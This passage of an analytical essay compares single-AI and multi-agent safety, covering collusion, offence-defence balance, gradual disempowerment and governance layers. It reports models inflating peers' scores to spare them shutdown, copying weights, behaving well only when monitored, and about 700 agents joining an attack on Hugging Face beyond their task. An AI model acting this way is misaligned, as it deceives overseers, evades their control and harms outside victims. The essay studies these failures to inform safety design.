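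An AI system that inflates grades is an unreliable checker whatever its reasons, which is a problem for any plan in which AI systems check one another. Some Claude models instead refused the task openly, at times because they considered the shutdown unethical. Open refusal could also interfere with human control, but the people in charge would at least know about it.

More capable models won't necessarily stop protecting their peers. In the Qwen 3.5 family, larger models generally did so less, although the decline wasn't steady. More reasoning before answering made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 less so. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the combined rate of misbehaviour barely changed over three stages of training. Copying parameters became less common, but behaving well only under monitoring became more common. This was a single small model, but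 the result suggests that developers who test for only one form of misbehaviour could mistake a shift to another form for an improvement.

These tasks took place in an invented company, and an agent may behave differently in ordinary work. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* reports that Potter's team has since reproduced the effect in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that programmers use to run agents. However, the other agent in the main experiments was only a name in the records and never did anything, so those experiments didn't test how two agents would behave if each could protect the other from shutdown.

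### A group that nobody planned

In most experiments, the researchers decide who belongs to the group and what it is for. A more open-ended community formed by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but the safeguards failed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. One coordinator handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Agents acting as recruiters persuaded some members to risk failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the group. About 700 agents eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

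### Limits of the evidence

The experiments cover only a few models. The market study's 90 runs under each set of rules came from six combinations of three models, and runs of the same combination tend to be similar. The researchers therefore also counted each combination as a single result, and all six improved with fines. If fines had no effect, the chance of all six changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. This is reasonable evidence that fines help, but much weaker than 90 independent runs would provide.

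Groups in the fishery tests are often copies of one model. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, builds each team this way so that differences in ability don't affect the results. But this makes the groups less realistic as societies, because agents in an open market would come from several developers and work for people with different aims.

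The tasks also leave out many of the things that keep real groups in order or disrupt them. Companies in the market experiment couldn't sign contracts, and no new competitor could enter when prices rose. An agent in the standard fishery can't report a cheat to the authorities. Adding these options might improve behaviour, but contracts and private conversations could also give agents new ways to collude.

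Short tests may miss slow changes, for better or worse. In twelve rounds of fishing, agents have little time to build reputations, which help many human communities cooperate, or to discover weaknesses in the rules. A monitor that works well for one run might do worse against agents that had spent a year studying it.

The Hugging Face incident involved real computers and a real victim, but its circumstances were unusual. Many of the agents that looked for help had, by mistake, received tasks that were impossible to complete properly, which gave them a strong reason to cheat. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the test never joined the group, so we can infer little from its size about how often such groups will form. More worryingly, over 90% of the 533 agents active in the group during the attack quickly took part, although they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside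 their task and unethical.

Outsiders also know about the incident mainly because OpenAI let them investigate. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and depended on the company for their records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account, but Wijk and colleagues report that the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although they found those agents often unreliable.

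The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they worried that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Only people with the same access can check those conclusions against the full records.

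## Would many AIs protect people better than one?

Many AIs would probably be safer for people than a single ruling AI, as long as they don't all share the same faults and defence isn't much harder than attack. Even then, people could slowly lose their influence to AIs that never attacked anyone.

### The one-in-ten argument

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned. If a large population survives instead, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. They tentatively conclude that people should prefer the large population.

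If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, then on average a tenth of the AIs are aligned, whether there is one or many. Having many just makes it less likely that people end up with no aligned AI. If there are ten AIs and their chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one is aligned is about 65%.

This depends heavily on the AIs being independent. If all ten are copies of one model, or if their developers all make the same mistake in training, either all ten are aligned or none are, and the chance of having an ally stays at 10%. If five AIs run on one model and five on another, the chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. It would be the same for a million agents split between two models.

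AI companies train their models on much of the same text and use similar methods, so their models probably share some faults. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, for example, found that eight models from six American and Chinese developers protected other agents. This shows that six companies can all fail to prevent the same unwanted behaviour, though it doesn't show that their models would share a fault as serious as a desire for power. The models also tried harder to preserve themselves when another model was present.

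Competition might also make each AI less likely to be aligned, because developers in a race have less time for safety work. If that chance fell from 10% to 5%, ten independent AIs would still include at least one ally about 40% of the time. At about 1%, people would be no more likely to have an ally among the ten than to have an aligned ruler.

### How many allies do people need?

In the 65% figure, a world with one friendly AI and nine hostile ones counts as a success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a "critical mass" of aligned AIs but don't say how large it would have to be. The table shows how much that size matters for ten independent AIs, each with a 10% chance of being aligned.

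| Aligned AIs needed | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.01% |

If people need three allies, they have a better chance with a single ruler. Luck matters less in a larger population. Out of 1,000 independent AIs, the number of aligned ones would nearly always be between 70 and 130. That would almost certainly be enough allies if people needed 5% of the population, but almost certainly too few if they needed 20%.

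Many AIs can also be riskier than one if alignment usually works. If each AI has a 90% chance of being aligned, a single ruler has a 10% chance of being misaligned, but with ten independent AIs there is a 65% chance that at least one is. People would be worse off with ten AIs if one misaligned AI could destroy everything, but better off if the other nine could stop it.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that people could keep some influence even if most AIs were misaligned, by joining a coalition as small countries do. History offers mixed support for this. In 1839 the European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality, and Britain went to war when Germany invaded in 1914, but Belgium still spent most of the war under occupation. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided all of Poland among themselves, partly because each could gain territory without upsetting the balance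 between them. Evenly matched AIs might divide humanity's resources in the same way. People would have more bargaining power if the AIs needed something from them, such as their work in chip factories, but they would lose that power once robots could do the work.

Wars between AIs could also kill people whom no AI was trying to harm. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity might become a "civilian casualty". They concede that if such wars were frequent, taking a single gamble on one AI might be safer.

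Drexler gives a reason to expect fewer wars in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. If AI could make the world a thousand times richer, each power would gain much more from keeping the peace than from taking a larger share. Suppose two equal powers have 0.5 each now and would have 500 each after a peaceful expansion. A power that attacks gets 900 if it wins but has only 0.5 if it loses. Drexler assumes that the value of wealth is logarithmic, so extra wealth matters less the more one has. An attack is then worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 92%. But an AI that valued every extra unit equally would attack if its chance were above 56%. His argument therefore works better for governments, whose citizens can only use so much, than for an AI with an open-ended goal.

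### Can AIs police one another?

People might need fewer aligned AIs if the misaligned ones reported each other. Drexler thinks designers can arrange this. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts a section of his 2019 report, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for completely selfish superintelligent systems. He lists conditions that help collusion and opposite conditions that disrupt it:

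| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plot works even if some refuse to join | One refusal ruins the plot |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposing aims |
| Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few narrow channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can see | One-off decisions that are hard to observe |
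| Everyone knows the overall situation | Systems lack shared knowledge of it |

Drexler argues that developers have ordinary commercial reasons to choose the conditions on the right. A company that wants reliable answers will use competing planners and critics, as the city did for its flood defences. Any one of those critics can expose a deception.

Extra critics help only as far as their failures are independent. If five critics fail independently, and each has a 30% chance of missing or hiding a dangerous flaw, all five will let it through only about 0.2% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that they all share a reason to hide it, the flaw gets through at least 5% of the time, however many similar critics the company adds.

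A common objection is that AIs much cleverer than their designers will find a way to cooperate if they would all gain from it. They might not need to communicate, because each could predict whether the others would stay silent. Drexler's answer is to give the systems opposing aims, so that a critic gains nothing from a proposer's plot. His answer is most convincing for a large group of systems that know little about one another, and much less so for two AIs that debate each other repeatedly, since only two have to agree. Monitors also need to understand deception to detect it, which would make them better at deceiving people if they colluded.

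The experiments on peer preservation seem to count against Drexler's view, since models inflated the scores of agents they were supposed to judge. Dawn Song, who led the research, warned that companies are rapidly deploying systems in which AIs monitor other AIs. According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), she wrote that if a monitor protects its peer, "the entire oversight architecture breaks".

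But these experiments didn't test the kind of system Drexler proposes. A single general-purpose model did the grading, and no rival critics checked its work. It could also read about its past work with the other agent and learn that a low score would lead to a shutdown. Drexler would give the grader only the answers it had to mark. This might well help, because the models protected their peers more often when the records described a good relationship. It would also help if the models have a general aversion to harming other agents, as the researchers suggested in Fortune (2026), because a grader that didn't know about the shutdown would see no harm to avoid.

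Cotra reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents in the attack often helped one another with no benefit to their own tasks. But they too could communicate freely and didn't need everyone to join. Such evidence counts more against Drexler's claim that developers will naturally choose the safer conditions. An office agent is more useful if it can read the company's shared files, but it may learn all about the other agents from them. Limits on communication also help only if they work in practice.

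In Axios, Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, offers the less alarming interpretation that the models are "just doing weird things". Even so, all eight models sometimes made the same kind of error, so critics that used them might all fail together. If each model instead behaved strangely in its own way, a few extra critics would catch most of the errors.

Drexler's argument also applies only to systems designed to check one another. In an open market, an agent that notices another company's agent breaking the law may gain nothing by reporting it, and could lose a customer. Governments can pay for such reports. American securities regulators give whistle-blowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases. A similar reward might persuade the owners of AI agents to let them report what they see, but it could also encourage false accusations.

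### Can the others contain a rogue AI?

Detecting a rogue AI isn't enough if nobody can stop it. Whether the other AIs can do so depends largely on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend.

A simple model shows why. Let *r* be the share of all AI resources that hostile AIs control, and let *k* be the number of units that defenders must spend to stop one unit of attack. The defenders control the remaining share, 1 − *r*, so they can hold off the attack if:

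**r × k < 1 − r, or r < 1 ÷ (1 + k)**

If defence takes as many resources as attack, the defenders can cope as long as hostile AIs control less than half of the resources. That limit falls to about 9% if defence takes ten times as many resources as attack, and to about 1% if it takes a hundred times as many. A single large rogue system might control more than 1%.

The model weakens the one-in-ten argument. If only a tenth of equally powerful AIs are aligned, they have to hold off opponents with nine times their resources, so defence would have to take less than a ninth of the resources that attack does. Otherwise people would have to hope that the hostile AIs were busy fighting one another or had little interest in attacking humans. A large population of AIs is much more reassuring if most of them are aligned, just as most societies can cope with a small minority of violent criminals.

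Defenders also need enough time. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix for the security flaw two months earlier, but the hospitals had not installed it on many of their computers. AI could make this kind of defence much quicker by finding and updating vulnerable machines automatically.

Speeding up the defence against a new disease would be harder. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first large countries authorised fully tested vaccines that December. Fully vaccinating half of the world's people took about another year. An AI that designed a vaccine in an afternoon would still have to wait for trials and factories, while an attacker might need to release a virus only once. A population of AIs that is good at containing a rogue hacker could therefore still be bad at containing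 a rogue biologist.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler proposes using AI to build defensive systems before an attack comes, on such a scale that attacking becomes pointless, with inspections to show that the systems are defensive. Aligned AIs could get a head start if they began before any rogue system was ready. But someone would have to pay for defences against a threat that hadn't appeared yet, and rival governments would have to trust the inspections. Drexler accepts that this cooperation won't happen automatically.

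### Losing without a takeover

People could also lose control in a world where every AI obeys its owner and none ever attacks. In a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies that automate their management to make decisions faster than their competitors. Automated mines sell to automated factories, which sell machines back to the mines. Eventually the companies form a network that mostly supplies itself and uses up resources that people need to survive. By the time people are sure this is happening, they depend on the network too much to shut it down.

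No particular company has to want this. If one of them holds back, its competitors take its customers and the process continues. Replacing a bad AI with a good one at a single company, or making each AI more obedient to its owner, would therefore change very little.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, describes a similar process in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on any population, living or not, whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies. AI systems could meet all of these conditions. If 1% of AI systems ignore any harm that the law doesn't forbid, and their numbers grow 20% faster each year than the rest, they will make up about half of all systems after 25 years and 99% after 50. Customers might never notice the trait and just choose the systems that earn the most money.

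Selection can also work in people's favour. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by choosing the animals that were safest and most useful to live with, and developers can choose which AI systems to copy in the same way. Competition becomes dangerous when the most profitable trait is one that people would reject if they understood it. One reason to expect this is Christiano's worry that AI will pursue whatever is easiest to measure. Alexander writes in *Book Review* that AI might strengthen some of society's worst tendencies without giving ordinary people a similar increase in power.

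### When a government no longer needs taxpayers

*Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, explains why such losses could be hard to reverse. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, spending and taxes. As AI replaces people in these roles, companies and governments have less reason to care what people want.

The process might begin with an accounting firm that replaces half its staff with AI and cuts its prices. Other firms have to follow or lose their clients. The same happens in law, transport and eventually most other industries. The economy grows enormously, but most of the income goes to the owners of AI systems and data centres. The table shows what this could do to a country that taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%.

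| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,700 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 |
| Tax from profits | 80 | 540 |
| Wages' share of this tax revenue | 69% | 14% |

Before automation, the government had a financial interest in its people's success. Spending on schools and hospitals partly paid for itself, because educated and healthy workers earned more and paid more tax. A general strike would have cut off most of the government's income. After automation, a strike would have much less effect, but a few AI companies could do serious damage by moving abroad. Ministers would therefore listen more to the companies, which could also use their own AI to draft laws and lobby for them.

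People could still vote, but governments have often shared power because they needed money. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years and recalled it in 1640 because he needed taxes to fight the Scots. A government that gets most of its income from a few companies has less reason to consult anyone else. If it also has automated police, it has less to fear from people who object. By then, voters who want to reverse the changes may no longer be able to.

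The government would have plenty of money to prevent this. In the example, workers' after-tax pay falls by 210 while government revenue rises by 370. The government could therefore compensate every worker in full and have 160 left over, but the danger is that nobody could force it to.

Countries that live on oil money provide some evidence of what might happen. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after companies found oil there in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor under a president who had seized power in 1979. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund. This suggests that people do better if they secure their rights before the government stops needing their taxes. Neither country is a perfect comparison, because even an oil-rich government needs people to run its hospitals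 and serve in its army.

### Law, property and trade

Hanson is more optimistic that people could live comfortably without being needed. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, describes a hypothetical world run by *ems*, software copies of human brains. Anyone can copy an em cheaply, so competition pushes ems' wages down to roughly the cost of running them. Ordinary people can't compete and have to live on their investments. Hanson thinks the economy might double every month or so. If investments grew equally fast, £1,000 would become about £4 million in a year, but people with no investments would gain nothing.

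He expects ems to respect people's property because they would depend on the same laws to deal with each other. Workers today could overpower pensioners and take their savings, but they don't, partly because this would make everyone's property less secure. AIs that owned things and traded with one another might have the same reason to leave people alone. This protection wouldn't require AIs to share human values, so it would be useful if alignment is difficult.

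But a society can rob one group while protecting everyone else's property. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Six years later, the army forced most of the Cherokee to leave, and other Americans went on buying and selling land. People would be safest if AIs couldn't easily separate human property from their own, for example because people and AIs held shares in the same companies.

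Trade offers some protection too. Even if AIs are better than people at everything, both can gain if people do the jobs where the AIs' advantage is smallest. But this doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. If an AI can do an hour of someone's work for 10p, employers won't pay a person much more than 10p for it. The main exceptions would be jobs where customers want a human, such as nursing or professional sport.

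People can also change the rules while they still have political power. For example, they could tax AI companies more heavily and give every citizen a share of the income. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But in 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half because the state was short of money, so the security of a dividend depends on how much political power its recipients have. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building AI tools for negotiation and collective decisions before progress becomes too fast. These tools might help voters and governments agree on such rules in time.

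New rules will be harder to maintain if companies can move to countries with weaker ones. Governments can cooperate to prevent this. In 2021, for example, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits. But in 2025, under pressure from the United States, the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies, which include most of the leading AI developers, from much of the scheme.

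## What technical safety work does each picture call for?

If one AI might take control of the world, the most urgent technical work is to align and test it before it can do so. If AI only gives advice, developers mainly need to make the advice accurate and keep the AI from acting. Services need limits on what each one may do, and a society of agents needs rules for how its members deal with one another. A few measures, such as protecting models from theft, are worthwhile in all four cases. Others suit only some cases, and a measure that makes a society of agents safer could help a single power take over.

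### Aligning one system before it is powerful

Tomašev and colleagues point out that researchers developed most alignment methods with a single powerful system in mind. The best known is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rated highly. This method suits a developer that has one model in its own laboratory and can keep retraining it until it behaves well.

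But a model can behave well in training and still have learned the wrong goal. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which researchers trained an AI on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the AI still got past the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had always been the same thing in training, so its training scores could not reveal the mistake. Testers therefore need to change the conditions deliberately, while the developer can still correct the system.

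Developers can also combine several methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques by which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The techniques that are easiest to add to current training shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, feedback from another AI and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor could both fail after a sudden jump in ability, because the supervisor might no longer be able to judge the new model's work. Smaller steps between models would reduce this danger, but human feedback would still fail once a model's work was too far beyond people for them to judge.

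Two other techniques complement each other better. In *AI debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. In *representation engineering*, researchers find the internal signals linked to a trait such as honesty and strengthen or weaken them. Debate fails if the debaters collude, but collusion doesn't affect representation engineering. A model that became deceptive early in training might fool representation engineering, but debate could expose it. Both could fail if a model behaved differently in new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they knew of no leading general model that had been trained through debate.

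### Making advice accurate

People who rely on an AI adviser need to know how far to trust it. An adviser is *calibrated* if, for example, the events it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Developers can encourage this through the way they score answers. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that believes an event is 70% likely can expect these penalties:

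- if it reports 70%: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = **0.21**
- if it reports 100%: 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = **0.30**

Honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. If developers instead reward answers that users find convincing, the AI may learn to sound more certain than it should.

Engineers also have to keep the adviser from acting, for instance by denying it network access. Bengio's Scientist AI proposal goes further and aims for a system with no goals at all. Dung and Mai find that it has fewer weaknesses than most techniques, but they expect such systems to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They call this kind of loss a *safety tax* and doubt that private companies will accept it. They also warn that a superintelligent chatbot could persuade people to give it more tools, so developers should test how persuasive an adviser is as well as how accurate.

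### Limiting each service

In Drexler's flood project, each system had a bounded task and a budget, and other systems checked its work. The technical problem is to keep systems within such limits. Tomašev and colleagues recommend *least privilege*, giving an agent only the permissions its role requires. An agent working as a data analyst might be able to read certain tables but not run code.

Permissions matter because attackers can hijack an agent without changing its model. For example, they might hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page might follow them and send out its user's private data. Tomašev and colleagues cite a system called CaMeL, in which a separate program controls where information can go, so even a hijacked agent can't send data where the rules forbid it.

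Separating roles works only if the checkers don't share the faults of whatever they check. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, applies this to AI agents that write and review scientific papers. He recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having each reviewer record a judgement before seeing the others'. Otherwise, five favourable reviews may provide little more evidence than one.

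In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) proposes that some agents write the rules for a job, others do it and others judge the result. This is a sensible precaution, but the paper is weak evidence that it works. Ruan belongs to a foundation that promotes its own digital token, and the paper's main example, an international financial settlement, is a design exercise.

### DeepMind's four layers for a society of agents

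Groups of agents can have abilities and faults that tests of a single model miss. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) therefore calls for better tests of groups. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further and propose four layers of protection.

*Market design* sets the rules under which agents trade. Agents would reach the internet, banks and power grids only through monitored channels, and would pay for problems they caused one another. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes it worse for everyone, so the market could charge a high fee for an entry that was 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. Before taking on a high-stakes job, an agent might have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.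 *Circuit breakers* would first slow the agents responsible for a dangerous surge in activity and then, if necessary, pause everything non-essential.

*Baseline agent safety* is the standard each agent must meet to enter the market and stay in it. Agents would need certificates showing that they could resist attacks, and would have to renew them as tests improved. Authorised people would also need a reliable way to stop an agent. Because the agent may have passed parts of its work to others, the market would have to track those parts and stop them too. Each agent would run in its own isolated environment and deal with the wider market only after passing local safety checks.

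*Monitoring and oversight* looks for harm that the rules have failed to prevent. Software would watch for warning signs, such as one group gathering unusual amounts of computing power. Some alert thresholds would be secret, as in a financial audit, because agents could otherwise stay just below them. Independent human overseers would have the authority to intervene, and specialised AIs would keep attacking the market to find its weak points.

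*Regulation* provides authority from outside the market. Courts could hold a group of agents liable as a single entity, as they do with a company. Insurers could charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls. Governments could tax any group that accumulated too much computing power. They could also agree on common standards, so that dangerous agents could not avoid the rules by moving elsewhere.

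Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of these measures are not fully developed. The market is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, but every channel they use is also a possible escape route. Safety checks also cost money. If a safe agent charges 12p for a job and a careless one charges 10p, customers who can't tell them apart will choose the careless one. Certificates could solve this, but only if customers will pay more for certified agents or the market excludes the rest.

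### Layers that fail together

Tomašev and colleagues say the four layers would be robust enough if their failures were largely uncorrelated. If each layer misses 10% of serious problems and the misses are independent, only one problem in 10,000 gets past all four. If there is also a 1% chance that a single fault disables every layer, about one in 100 gets through.

Such shared faults could arise if the same model ran the traders, the overseer that judges their bonds and the monitoring software. An attacker who captured the market's central directory might be able to falsify identities, release bonds and switch off the circuit breakers. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the danger of capture and see a tension between central enforcement and a decentralised market.

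A weaker layer can be more useful than a stronger one if its failures overlap less with those of the other layers. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of problems. If a second layer misses only 5%, but the first misses all of those too, 5% of problems still get through. If the second layer instead misses 20%, independently of the first, only 2% get through. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favour techniques that fail for different reasons, even if they fail more often.

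### Roles, sanctions and audits

*Institutional* approaches govern agents through roles, sanctions and audits, instead of relying only on the goals each agent learned in training. Evans and colleagues compare this to a court, which works because the judge, lawyers and jury have well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Under their proposal, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program for discrimination. They argue that human feedback can't scale to billions of agents because it resembles a parent correcting a child. They overstate the difficulty, since a developer that corrects a model once also corrects every future copy, though that correction may not prepare the copies for how they will affect one another.

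The best test so far is the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. Enforcing fines cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban had little effect. Their rules formed a *governance graph*, a public map of the standings a company could have and what would move it between them. Evidence of collusion could move a company from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and better behaviour could restore its standing. The monitor issued 303 warnings but only 12 suspensions. It turned down 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough.

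Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also give a condition for sanctions to deter a company that cares only about profit:

**chance of a sanction × cost of the sanction ≥ extra profit from collusion**

In Lin and colleagues' version of this market, collusion raised a company's profit per round by about 356, to 1,800. A fine of 35% of that profit would be 630, so a monitor that judged each round separately would have to catch at least 57% of violations to deter them. With a fine of 100%, it would have to catch only 20%. Larger fines can make up for weaker monitoring, but they also make false accusations more damaging. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) warns that harsh sanctions could also discourage useful cooperation.

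In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the agents wrote their own fishing laws. When fish were plentiful, the group lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving in 75.0% of runs with self-government, compared with 52.5% without it. This difference could still be chance, because it was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, self-government raised the share of such runs only from 0% to 2.5%. A shared reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5%, so resources mattered as well as the power to make laws.

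What agents saw about a proposed law also affected how they voted. In a controlled test, a law that removed a member passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later round. People who design rules for agents therefore need to test what the agents will see when they make a choice.

These tests are still far from an open society of agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that market studies often use only two agents and fixed ways of interacting. Törnberg proposes running matched populations of agents under different rules, so that researchers could attribute differences in the results to the rules. He treats lessons from human institutions only as a starting point, because agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways.

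### Which agent should pay the fine?

Sanctions for agents work only if someone can identify the offender and make the penalty fall on it. The companies in the market experiment couldn't close and reopen under new names, but real agents might. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man in 2030 who lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the arrangement.

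Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* links an action to a responsible person or company, which is enough to sue a careless owner. *Thick identity* picks out a lasting agent with stable goals, so that the law can influence the agent itself. They think the law will need both, because agents will do things their owners can't foresee or prevent.

Reputation has the same weakness as fines. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that cheats, abandons its damaged identity and returns to the market under a new one. Suppose a good reputation is worth £1,000 in future business and a new identity costs £50. Cheating pays if it brings in more than £1,050. If the agent would also lose a £5,000 bond, cheating is profitable only if it brings in more than £6,050. However, a bond that large might keep out honest newcomers.

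Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable digital identity tied to a verified legal owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a system in which new agents inherit their creators' reputation and any agent that serves a sanctioned one risks being sanctioned too. This would make it harder for an agent to escape sanctions by copying itself, but it could also punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

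Arbel and colleagues propose an *algorithmic corporation*, which people would own and AIs would run. It would hold money and computing power, and its legal acts would require a digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have good reason to keep out any AI with different goals, because they could lose resources they need through its misconduct. The corporation would be a lasting entity that the law could fine, but only if AIs can't easily get computing power elsewhere. AIs would also control a great deal of property, which could speed up the gradual loss of human influence.

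Containment depends less on identity than deterrence does. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) recommends limiting how fast a misbehaving agent can act and suspending its privileges. These measures work even on an agent that keeps no memory and can't learn from punishment. They can still fail if the owner sends in fresh copies faster than the market can block them, so thin identity still matters.

### Which measures suit which picture?

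The ratings below are judgements based on these arguments, because no experiment has compared the measures across all four pictures. "No effect" includes effects too small to matter much.

| Measure | One AI might take control | AI only advises | Bounded services | Society of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align and test each model before release | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Reward calibrated answers | No effect | Helps | Helps | No effect |
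| Require human approval of every action | Helps | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Separate roles and narrow permissions | Helps | No effect | Helps | Helps |
| Fine agents or make them post bonds | No effect | No effect | No effect | Helps |
| Give one authority the power to suspend any agent | Can harm | No effect | Helps | Helps |
| Train AI to obey its operator in everything | Can harm | Helps | Helps | No effect |
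| Protect models from theft | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Let each operator reliably stop its own AI | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Keep records that nobody can secretly change | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

A deceptive AI could give perfectly calibrated answers until it was ready to seize power, and well-informed agents can still collude. Human approval is pointless for an adviser that takes no actions, and people couldn't approve actions fast enough in a large society of agents. A central power to suspend agents is useful against a rogue one, but whoever captured that power could disable every rival. Complete obedience makes an AI less likely to seize power for itself but more useful to people who want to seize it.

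### Choosing between two measures

Suppose a funder can pay for either more testing of the most capable models or market controls such as identities, bonds and circuit breakers. The table shows how many percentage points each option would take off the chance of a catastrophe, depending on which picture describes the main danger. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Option | One AI might take control | AI only advises | Bounded services | Society of agents |
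|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Market controls | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that the main danger is one AI taking control, 10% that it is bad advice, 20% that it is services and 20% that it is a society of agents. Ben's figures are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The expected benefit is the average of each row, weighted by these probabilities:

- **Ana, testing:** 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.5 points
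- **Ana, market controls:** 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 0.7 points
- **Ben, testing:** 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.3 points
- **Ben, market controls:** 0.1 × (−1) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.1 points

Ana should fund testing and Ben should fund market controls, even though they agree on how well each measure works. If the chances for advice and services stay at 10% and 20%, the two options are equally good when the chance is 30% for one AI taking control and 40% for a society of agents.

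The choice also depends on how well the measures work. If market controls were worth only 3 points in a society of agents, testing would be better whenever the chance of one AI taking control was above about 19%. Researchers have tested such controls only in very simple markets, so funding larger experiments first might be better than either option. A funder could also split the money, especially if the first few million pounds spent on each measure did the most good.

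### What helps in all four

The table lists four measures that help whichever picture is right. Aligning and testing each model is the main defence against a takeover by one AI, and it also makes advisers and services more reliable. It is part of DeepMind's plan for a society of agents, but it can't replace rules for that society.

Protecting models from theft keeps the other safeguards in place, because a thief could turn an adviser into an agent, run a service without its classifiers, or release thousands of copies into a market. If the stolen model were a possible singleton, a hostile group could also gain the most capable AI in the world. Protection from theft doesn't help with models whose weights are already public.

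A reliable way to stop an AI is useful for withdrawing a faulty adviser or service as well as halting a dangerous agent. Developers should test it under realistic conditions, including when the AI has copied itself or delegated work. It has to work before an AI becomes powerful enough to resist, so it offers little protection after a takeover.

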